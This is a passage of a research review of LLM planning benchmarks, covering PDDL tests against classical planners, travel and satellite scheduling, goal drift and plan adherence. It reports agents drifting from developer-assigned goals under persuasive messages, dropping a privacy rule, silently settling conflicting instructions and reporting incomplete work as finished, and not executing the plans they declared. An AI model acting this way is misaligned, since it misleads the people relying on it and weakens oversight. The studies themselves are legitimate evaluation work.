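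A planning program called Fast Downward solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred problems. The group now called o1-preview an "approximate reasoner" instead of a retriever, but still considered it unreliable and expensive.

### Frontier models against the best planners

The test by Corrêa and colleagues, first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026, was much harder. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that no model could have seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. Each model received the two PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a short list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the result.

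The models were compared with three planning programs, each of which had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core. LAMA is a standard baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved. The disguised versions used random strings for all names.

| System | Plain names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
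| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The models produced valid plans of several hundred actions. At 99% accuracy per action, a plan of 200 actions would be valid only 13% of the time, so their error rates on these tasks must have been far below 1% per action.

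"Rival" is the right word for the result, because the order at the top depends on the choice of domains:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
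| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. In the other six domains, it solved 156 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 181. The 11-task lead is also small, given that it comes from a single attempt. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with disguised names than with plain ones, probably by chance.

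Even with the names disguised, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone in its written reasoning, and it may have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. It never recognised the other four domains. Disguising the names reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been much larger in the unrecognised domains.

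The planning programs used far fewer computing resources than the language models. They typically needed seconds on one core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. The language models also used orders of magnitude more energy. Corrêa and colleagues did not give the planners comparable resources, so the scores do not show which method makes better use of a given amount of computing.

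Any valid plan counted, even one with unnecessary moves. In Blocksworld, Gemini often started by moving every block to the table. This approach solves the Sussman anomaly in three moves without requiring the model to work out how the goals conflict. High Blocksworld scores are therefore weaker evidence that a model can handle conflicting goals than the history of the puzzle suggests.

### What remains of the sceptical case

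These results refute the claim that language models cannot produce valid plans on their own. They also refute the idea that models can only retrieve correct plans, unless retrieval includes recalling a general method. Even if Gemini recalled a recipe for stacking blocks, it still had to apply the recipe to a new arrangement and keep track of the state for hundreds of actions, which sceptics had said models could not do.

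Other parts of the sceptical case have held up. Language models still offer no guarantee that their plans are valid, so anyone who needs one must also use a checker. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. Planning software also needs far less computation for any problem already written in PDDL, and it is still clearly better at finding a shortest plan.

Some of the best models have become less dependent on names, but not all have. GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks when the names were disguised, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the symbols of Blocksworld a few at a time, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no changes to 40.0% with every symbol renamed. The language model attempted every problem either way, but it wrote more malformed or impossible actions when the symbols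 were renamed.

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that success now varies widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems unaided, while GPT-5.4 solved 33%. When GPT-5.4 instead translated the problems into PDDL and passed them to planning software, with validators to catch errors, it solved all of them. This approach resembles what Kambhampati recommended. GPT-5.4's low unaided score is odd, because it averaged 28% across four PlanBench domains while the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 77%. The gap may reflect how much reasoning the settings allowed. Another language model also did the grading, so these figures are less reliable than results from VAL.

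The most impressive scores since then come from Google DeepMind. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks that required digging blocks out of many towers and stacking them in a new one. The model found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 such blocks. LAMA began to fail or give longer plans than necessary at about 25, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the tasks. However, the planners had only 60 seconds, compared with 30 minutes in the test by Corrêa and colleagues.

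Gemini wrote about 47 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning for each action in a puzzle's shortest possible plan, regardless of that plan's length. This suggests that it was working through the moves one by one. Its failures clustered among the longest stretches of reasoning, so it may have been limited by how much reasoning it could write before losing track or running out of room.

The main version of these tasks was very long, but its subgoals hardly conflicted, because no tower contained more than one of the required blocks and digging out one never interfered with another. When Bohnet and colleagues put two required blocks in each tower, Gemini still found a valid plan about 58% of the time, but its plans were 25–35% longer than necessary, and the share of tasks with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. (The 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Gemini's successful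 plans in the main version were always optimal.) STRIPS showed the same weakness when it used five actions on a problem that needed only three. Conflict between the goals made the plans wasteful but not invalid, so a test that accepts any valid plan would not detect it.

### Judging moves and judging what is reachable

A single score can also hide differences between the skills that planning requires. ACPBench Hard tests these skills separately, with 130 questions of each of eight kinds. Some questions concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what state an action leads to. Others concern all the sequences of actions that could follow. A fact is *reachable* if some sequence of actions makes it true, and a *landmark* is a fact that every valid plan must make true at some point. In the three-block problem, "A is clear" is a landmark because no plan can move A until C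 is off it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked whether one underlying ability explains the answers. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. With one ability, the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

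$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. The version that fitted best has two abilities and multiplies the probabilities:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2})$$

Because the two chances are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the first is 95% and the second is 20%, the model gets the question right 19% of the time.

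The first ability covers judging individual moves, and the second covers reachability and landmarks. Larger models did better on the first, as did models that reasoned in writing before answering, but neither size nor written reasoning helped much with the second. This difference is more persuasive evidence for two separate abilities than the statistical fit, which is only moderate support for exactly two. The two-ability version predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for the one-ability version.

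On yes-or-no questions about which actions could ever become possible, models that wrote out their reasoning got 63% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. They got 3% right when they had to produce the answer themselves. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make this ability look much better than it is.

In one experiment, Qwen3.5-27B, one of the larger models, could use a list of reachable facts but had trouble producing one. On questions about reachable facts, it scored 57% with ordinary written reasoning and 70% when the researchers supplied a complete list. When it had to write a program to generate the list, it scored only 35%, mostly because the program described the puzzle incorrectly.

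The models all had at most 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and none was a leading commercial system. DeepSeek-R1 is about 25 times as large as the largest of them, but it still solved far fewer of the tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The best models may therefore not have this weakness.

A high score on solvable puzzles would not settle this, because finding one valid plan doesn't require knowing what is unreachable. An agent needs that knowledge when its task is impossible. If the lunch budget were $1,500, neither of the two rooms would do, and the agent should report this before paying for one. o1-preview had this kind of difficulty with impossible goals. VAL cannot help either, because it only checks whether a given plan works and so cannot confirm that none exists.

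### What the puzzles leave out

Whoever writes a PDDL file has already done a good part of the planning, because the file contains every relevant fact and hardly any irrelevant ones. An agent organising a lunch has to discover that the room bans outside caterers and realise that this matters. In a PDDL version of the task, the ban would be in the file as a precondition. Finding such facts is different from having the general knowledge that Kambhampati attributes to language models, because the rules of a particular room are not in the training data.

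In these puzzles, the rules also never change and every action works. The goal is a list of facts that must all hold, so there is never a reason to give up one for another. By contrast, a caterer may fail to reply or may raise the price, and the person who asked for the lunch might rather go $50 over budget than serve cold food.

Above all, the model only writes the plan and does not carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, measured the effect of execution with everything else held constant. They described 50 PDDL tasks in ordinary language and gave them to four models in two ways. In one, the model wrote a complete plan. In the other, it acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state at any time, but an impossible action ended the run.

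All four models did worse when they acted than when they submitted a plan. GPT-4o's best success rate on the solvable tasks was 77.5% when it wrote a plan and 40% when it acted. Acting should not have been harder, because an agent could read the task, write out the whole plan and then carry it out, which the researchers prove would do at least as well as submitting the plan. The agents inspected the state before only 7% of their actions, and about two-thirds of their runs on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. Having a second copy of the model review each action before it took effect did not raise the success rate.

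Too little inspection cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that writes a plan in advance can't inspect anything either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents more likely committed to one action after another without a complete plan. They tested older models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and ran each setup once, so the size of the gap may not carry over to newer agents. Ending a run at the first impossible action is also harsher than most real settings, where an agent would see an error message and could try something else.

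## Tests with layered goals and competing constraints

A solvable PDDL puzzle always has a plan that meets every goal. In everyday projects, goals compete for money and time, and people sometimes give instructions that can't all be followed.

### Three kinds of conflict

*Subgoals can undo each other*, as in the three-block problem, which is solved by doing them in the right order. The formal puzzles include this kind of conflict, and the most direct test of it is the set of Blocksworld tasks in which Gemini 3 Pro had to dig two blocks out of each tower.

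*Several choices can draw on one budget.* The agent can afford the $500 room or the $45 meals, but not both. It has to add up what the whole plan uses, whether the budget is in dollars, hours or seats. Tests of travel planning, shopping and satellite scheduling include shared budgets.

Instructions can conflict. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling errors in agents, gives the example of a request for a ticket that is both cheap and fast, with no stated priority. If the cheap ticket is slow, better sequencing or budgeting won't help. The agent has to know which instruction matters more, or ask. Experiments on goal drift and on contradictory prompts cover this kind of conflict.

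### How DeepPlanning builds and checks its tasks

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the most detailed test of shared budgets. It gives agents 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English versions, and 120 shopping tasks. For a travel task, the agent writes a minute-by-minute schedule for up to seven days, with all the costs. For a shopping task, it fills a cart with the right products and coupons. For both kinds of task, the agent has to look up the facts with search tools, and the database for a trip contains 7,708 records on average.

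The team built each task backwards from a solution:

1. A program picks a skeleton, such as two cities and a date, or a set of products with a common theme.
2. It adds personal requirements, such as a flight after 7:00 or a product with a rating above 4.7.
3. It adds obstacles that the agent can discover only by searching. An attraction may be closed on the planned day, or a coupon may make a cart of dearer products the cheapest one.
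4. It adjusts the database so that exactly one best solution remains. A language model then turns the requirements into a conversational request, and human experts check the result.

A language model converts each itinerary into a fixed format, and code then scores it. The commonsense score covers eight areas, including opening hours, travel times and correct sums, and a plan passes an area only if it passes every check in it. The personal score is 1 if the plan meets all the traveller's requirements and 0 otherwise. A travel plan counts as fully correct only if both scores are perfect. In the shopping tasks, the cart has to match the one correct cart exactly.

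### Why high partial scores produce few correct plans

GPT-5.2, the best model in the January 2026 paper, passed 88.5% of the commonsense areas and met all the personal requirements on 83.3% of trips, but only 35.0% of its travel plans were fully correct.

Much of this gap is plain multiplication. If a plan has ten independent constraints and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, its chance of meeting all ten is

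$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

This is the compounding formula with constraints in place of steps. For GPT-5.2, with eight areas at 88.5% and the personal requirements at 83.3%, the same calculation gives $0.885^8 \times 0.833 \approx 0.31$, close to the actual 35.0%.

Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard, last updated in March 2026, adds a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The "if independent" column below gives the product of each model's partial scores.

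| Model | Commonsense areas passed | All personal requirements met | Fully correct, if independent | Fully correct, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 24% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 31% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 11% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 65.9% | 10% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 57.7% | 2% | 5.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had slightly lower partial scores than GPT-5.2 but produced far more correct plans, because its errors were concentrated in fewer trips. Its incorrect plans passed only about 64% of the commonsense areas on average, compared with 82% for GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2's failed plans typically had one or two things wrong. A reader would probably approve such a plan, even though it is useless if the error is a missed train. Average partial scores can therefore rank two agents in the wrong order for anyone who needs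 a trip that works.

The multiplication also means that a low rate of correct plans, such as the 35.0%, is not in itself evidence of trouble with conflicts, because an agent that makes ten unrelated slips fails just like one that can't reconcile a budget with an itinerary. Zhang and colleagues therefore reviewed 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5. The most common errors, 101 in travel and 52 in shopping, concerned the plan as a whole, such as two activities at the same time or a poor combination of coupons. These errors are better evidence of trouble with conflicts, although the category also includes sending the traveller to the same type of restaurant too often, which involves no conflict.

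The shopping results are less reliable than the travel results. In March, Qwen changed several shopping tasks and corrected errors in the answer key. GPT-5.2's share of exactly correct carts then rose from 54.2% to 61.4%, while GPT-5's fell from 44.2% to 42.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 got 56.2% of the carts right.

### TravelPlanner and its successors

DeepPlanning's forerunner, *TravelPlanner* (2024), introduced much the same scoring. A plan has to satisfy eight commonsense requirements and all the explicit ones, such as the budget. The *final pass rate* is the share of plans that satisfy every requirement, and GPT-4's was 0.6%.

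Current scores depend heavily on the harness. Wizwand's *Planning on TravelPlanner (Pass@1)* (2026), a listing on a site that collects benchmark results, puts GPT-5-Chat at about 39% in April 2026, with or without a ReAct loop, and at 59% in the best harness on the list. *TriFlow* (2025) reports a final pass rate of 91.1% on the 180 validation tasks with GPT-4o, a much older model. Its harness retrieves the facts, plans, and then repairs the plan in up to eight rounds. On tasks of medium difficulty, Wizwand's *Planning on TravelPlanner Medium* (2026) lists 93.3% for the system from *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) and 1.7% for a ReAct agent. These results come from different subsets and metrics, so small differences between them are not meaningful, but the gap between 39% and 91% is hard to explain that way.

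The likely explanation is that, as with LLM-Modulo, a model that often breaks rules can still produce good plans if software keeps checking them. But whoever writes the checks has to know the rules. *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents* (2024) criticizes TravelPlanner's scoring for including "odd rules" and reports a separate experiment in which the agents did not receive them. A harness designer who has studied the scoring can write checks for such rules. For a real trip, nobody has written down everything the traveller cares about, so a score above 90% on TravelPlanner is weak evidence that an agent can plan one well.

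*TREK* (July 2026), a harder travel test, supports this reading. GPT-5.6, the best model tested, produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of 533 solvable trips, while the median agent managed 6.6%. GPT-5.6 seldom invented facts, and 86.3% of its plans were physically possible. Most of its failures came from missing the traveller's stated or implied needs, and it met all of these on only 50.7% of the trips. It correctly refused 97.0% of impossible requests, so at least in travel planning, the best models have largely overcome o1-preview's weakness on impossible tasks.

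### Scheduling satellites with scarce resources

Satellite operators usually have more requests than they can serve, so a planner must choose which ones to drop, whereas in travel tests a good enough plan satisfies everybody. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first released in January 2026 as AstroReason-Bench and since revised, tests this choice with seven families of space-mission problems. In one family, 257 to 333 requests compete for a week of time on the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft.

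The agent receives the mission files, a description of the task, programming libraries and a checker, and has two hours to submit a schedule. The checker reconstructs the schedule and rejects it if, for example, a satellite would have to turn too fast or the Earth would block its view. A valid schedule gets a score for its value to the mission. On one Earth-observation problem, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 1,415 of 1,947 requested tasks, which made up 68.5% of the total by weight. Its score was 70.9 once turnaround time and energy use were included.

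Wang, Chen and colleagues compared five agents with specialised solvers and published solutions, using five test problems per family:

| Family | Best agent | Best reference |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna time for distant spacecraft | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Revisiting targets often | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Relaying communications | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| Choosing photographs | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Earth-observation requests | 72.9 | 76.0 |
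| Covering a region | 73.2 | 86.4 |
| Stereo images | 68.9 | 96.1 |

The best agents beat the references in four families and came close in a fifth. This is strong evidence that language model agents can handle scarce resources when the value of each request is explicit, although the references are not proven to be optimal and five problems per family is a small sample. The successful agents wrote a small scheduling program for each problem, compared its results with the checker's, and corrected it, rather than reasoning through thousands of options in words.

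Using the checker often made a large difference to an agent's score. Claude Opus 4.6 ran it about 14 times per problem when designing satellites to revisit targets, and got the highest score of any agent or reference. It never ran the checker on the regional problems and scored 21.2. Checking alone was not enough, since MiniMax M2.7 ran the checker about 19 times per relay problem and scored zero every time.

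A schedule can also follow every rule and accomplish nothing, as an empty relay schedule does. Of the 175 runs, 12.6% ended with an invalid schedule and another 9.1% with a valid one that scored zero. Kimi K2.6 submitted valid schedules for all 35 problems but averaged 0.25 points out of 100 on stereo images, because its photographs rarely formed usable pairs. An observer who saw only that the checker had accepted every schedule would have badly overestimated this agent.

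### Separating conflict from length

There is much less evidence on conflicts between goals than on task length. Researchers can lengthen a task and measure the effect, and forecasters have estimates of how long many tasks take people. None of the travel or satellite tests varies how strongly the constraints interact while keeping the number of necessary steps constant. DeepPlanning's scores fall as trips grow from two days to seven, but longer trips require more searches as well as having more constraints that can conflict. Its shopping tasks come closer to separating these effects, because the harder levels add rules that link the items in a cart, such as coupon timing. The three models that Zhang and colleagues compared got fewer carts right at those levels.

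Studies of layered goals have the opposite limitation, because the layers rarely conflict. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of its runs on WebArena-Lite, the set of website tasks that Erdogan and colleagues also used. Giving Gemini explicit subgoals raised its success rate by about ten percentage points. The subgoals helped it find the next step towards a distant goal, but the result does not show that they would help when completing one subgoal interferes with another.

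### Goal drift

When instructions conflict over a long run, an agent may start out following the right one and gradually abandon it, which researchers call *goal drift*. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, assigned a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent then received emails and news stories with arguments for pursuing profit instead, but no direct instruction to change its goal.

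Every stock suited either one goal or the other, so the agent's purchases revealed which goal it was pursuing. If $\phi$ is the share of the available money that it invested in line with its assigned goal, then

$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{no pressure}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}})$$

If an agent invests 80% in line with its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. The team averaged the score over 20 runs.

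All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the messages argued for the environment. A blunter prompt, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal", nearly eliminated the drift.

A harder version combined contradictory goals with subgoals that undo each other. The agent first had to make money for up to 64 quarters, as a means to its real goal of reducing emissions. Once the fund met a target, the agent had to switch to low-emission stocks and sell the polluting ones it had bought. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of making money. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, and even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, it only occasionally failed to sell the polluting stocks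 it already held. All the models were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

Context length alone does not seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making quarters with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. They think the models were imitating their own earlier actions, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

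Newer models resist the pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-quarter test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found practically no drift. The newer models then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its goal, and several continued in the wrong direction. After a 32-quarter version with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten quarters. The others typically recognised the goal and invested new money correctly, but did not sell the old stocks. An agent that inherits a half-finished project from another agent, or from its own earlier session, could have the same difficulty. The effect depends on the setting, since most models recovered much more easily in a second simulation, where agents ordered a queue of hospital patients.

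*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' drift from an instruction depends on what the instruction requires. Each agent completed 12 programming tasks under a standing rule, while comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule put speed ahead of a security check and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations to violating the rule in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security, GPT-5 mini hardly drifted. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, dropping a rule that protected users' privacy when comments argued that the data would be more useful without the rule.

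These scores measure obedience, which is not always the same as doing well. In the hospital simulation, the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, so an agent that treated the sickest patients first counted as drifting. The experiments also give the agent only two goals, with a clear rule about which takes priority, and the newest models tested are from 2025. They therefore provide little evidence about how a current agent would trade off five legitimate aims of differing importance.

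### Settling a conflict silently

An agent that can't meet every requirement may drop one and carry on. Suppose the retirement lunch has a budget of $1,500. Room B costs $700 and its caterer charges $30 a head, so the agent can book the room and order 26 meals for $1,480. It then reports that it has booked the room, hired the caterer and stayed within the budget. All of this is true, and every item on its to-do list is ticked. But the order is fourteen meals short, and nobody will notice until someone compares it with the original request or the guests sit down to eat.

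Agents often make such choices without mentioning them. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models contradictory instructions, such as two different ways of capitalising the same name. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the two instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. The models' choices also depended on layout, which the person writing the instructions would probably not expect to matter. Among replies that followed one of the instructions, 72–95% followed the first when both were in the same message, compared with 23–63% when they were in separate messages.

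*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an agent's stored notes about the user contradicted its instructions for a task. In 89.0% of 1,383 runs, the agent did not mention the conflict, and in 5.9% it stopped to ask. When the agent resolved the conflict by calling a tool, it wrote no text with the call 98.8% of the time. The format is therefore part of the problem, since a tool call has no natural place for an explanation. A harness could require an explanation, or make the agent list unmet requirements in its final message.

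A model that stays silent about a conflict may still have noticed it. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that language models, especially commercial ones, are good at detecting conflicting instructions when asked to look for them. Agents also do better when the conflict makes the whole task impossible and refusing is a recognised option. GPT-5.6, for example, scored 97.0% on impossible trips. In *Trip+* (2026), where travellers change their requests during a conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded appropriately about 85% of the time when it had to decide whether to plan, ask a question or report that the trip was infeasible. A conflict that leaves most of the task possible is probably riskier, because the agent can then deliver something that looks finished.

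Planning software can make the choice explicit. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that finds which sets of goals the user could give up to make an unsolvable task solvable, and uses a language model to explain the options. For the lunch, it could show that dropping either the $1,500 limit or the requirement to feed all forty guests would be enough, and let the host decide. But the system needs a formal list of the goals, which nobody has written for most everyday projects.

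## Experiments on whether agents carry out the plans they state

If an agent orders 26 meals for 40 guests without mentioning the change, anyone can find the departure from its plan by comparing the plan with the record of its actions. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* for thousands of runs by three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B.

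### Checking actions against a declared plan

Each model worked under three conditions, with the same tools and the same limit of 24 actions:

1. *ReAct.* The model acts one step at a time without a stated plan.
2. *Plan+ReAct.* The model first chooses a type of plan and writes one. The harness puts the plan in the context and runs the same ReAct loop, so nothing makes the model follow it.
3. *Routing.* The model chooses a type of plan, and the harness hands the task to a program built to run that type.

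There are four types of plan. A *predefined* plan is a fixed list of steps. A *sequential* plan lets the agent revise the remaining steps after each result. A *hierarchical* plan splits the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. In a *search* plan, the agent writes up to four plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a language model picks the best run.

The tasks came from four benchmarks. ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, supplied 134. Mind2Web and WebArena, which both consist of website tasks, supplied 1,341 and 204. SWE-bench Verified supplied 500 tasks in which the agent has to fix real bugs reported in open-source software.

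A program checks whether the agent in a Plan+ReAct run followed its plan. It removes the parts of the plan that aren't actions and tries to match each remaining step to something the agent did. The run passes only if every step has a match and the matches occur in the planned order. Extra actions don't count against it. In one run, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it in the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent had to visit a second countertop to find the mug, which the rule allows, but the run would have failed if the agent had skipped the sink.

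The abstract states that 22–45% of runs kept their plan on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench. The full results go lower, to 12.1% for Gemma on SWE-bench. WebArena was easier, at 42–68% depending on the model. Longer plans fared much worse, as the results for Qwen show:

| Benchmark | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.7% | 66.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
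| Mind2Web | 36.1% | 62.4% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.5% | 47.9% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| WebArena | 42.2% | 65.9% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 5.4% |

Some of this fall is due to compounding, because one missing step fails the whole run. On Mind2Web, the 31.5% for plans of four or five steps corresponds to a 77% chance of carrying out each step. At that rate, about 19% of plans with six or seven steps would succeed, and 10% of those with eight to ten, which is close to the actual figures. So Qwen was about as likely to carry out any given step of a long plan as of a short one. On ALFWorld, the same calculation predicts 23% for six or seven steps, but the actual figure was 9.5%, so compounding doesn't explain the whole fall there. The longer plans may have belonged to harder tasks or run into the limit of 24 actions.

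The percentages are also less precise than they look. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. The program therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but people don't agree well on whether an agent followed its plan. Matching errors would also add up over a long plan and make the fall look steeper.

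### Sensible revision and drift

An agent should depart from its plan when it learns the plan is wrong. For example, it should drop the step "hire a caterer" if the only affordable room bans outside caterers. The matching rule can detect that a step is missing, but not why.

One run that Oota and colleagues print shows how a single verdict of "not kept" can cover both a reasonable change of plan and aimless repetition. The agent had to heat a tomato and throw it away, and its search plan had one branch for a tomato in the fridge and another for a tomato on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato there, following the second branch. Taken literally, the rule would require the agent to carry out both branches and throw a tomato away twice. But the agent then spent the rest of the run opening, closing and reusing the microwave, and never got to the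 bin.

Search plans were rare, so they hardly affect the totals. Sequential plans are a bigger problem because DeepSeek chose them for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks in every round of testing. By definition, a sequential plan allows the agent to change the remaining steps. An agent that changed them would be following its declared approach but would still fail the check.

The predefined plans are better evidence because the model had committed to a fixed list. DeepSeek kept to 29.6% of these plans on SWE-bench and 29.0% on Mind2Web. This is good evidence that having a plan in the context doesn't ensure that the agent follows it, even when the agent has declared that it won't revise the plan. However, these results don't show that leaving the plan was a mistake.

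For that, one has to compare departures with results. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, did so for 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for fixing bugs. Here, the plan came from the developer and not from the agent. It had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. The team scored each run on three measures:

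- *Coverage* is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run.
- *Order* is the largest share of the phases whose first appearances are in the planned order.
- *Fidelity* is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

The compliance score is their geometric mean:

$$\text{PC} = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

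An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits has a coverage of 0.5, an order score of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so its compliance is about 0.63.

Two of the four models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, complied with the plan significantly more in the runs where they fixed the bug. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. GPT-5 mini complied slightly less when it succeeded, though this could be chance. It tended to skip the reproduction test on easy bugs, where the bug report often gave the location of the fault, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Skipping the test on easy bugs looks like good judgement, but a compliance score would penalise it.

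The plan sometimes did harm. For each model, there were between 4 and 16 bugs that it fixed without a plan but consistently failed to fix with one, though Liu and colleagues warn that the models may have known some of the fixes from their training data. In the cases they inspected, the model had followed the plan's instruction to write a reproduction test, got the test wrong and then kept changing the code to satisfy it. Overall, though, every model fixed more bugs with the plan, including the DeepSeek models, which had often ignored parts of it.

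The best evidence that drifting from the plan is harmful is that all four models fixed more bugs when the harness repeated the plan every five steps. If most departures from the plan had been sensible, the reminders should not have helped. But the compliance score rose for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three, so the reminders may have helped in some other way, such as by keeping the agent from searching irrelevant folders within a phase.

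So both things happen, but neither study reports how often each does. A cleaner experiment would change the environment in half of the runs to make one planned step pointless, and compare how often agents dropped that step in each half.

### What enforcing the plan achieves

Oota and colleagues' main result is that running DeepSeek's plans through a matching program raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The higher figures come from imposing one type of plan on every task in a benchmark, rather than enforcing the type the model declared. The team used search on ALFWorld and hierarchical on SWE-bench, which they identified as the best types from those same results. The table shows the results of the two methods separately.

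| Benchmark | ReAct, no plan | Plan+ReAct | Declared type enforced | Best single type enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |

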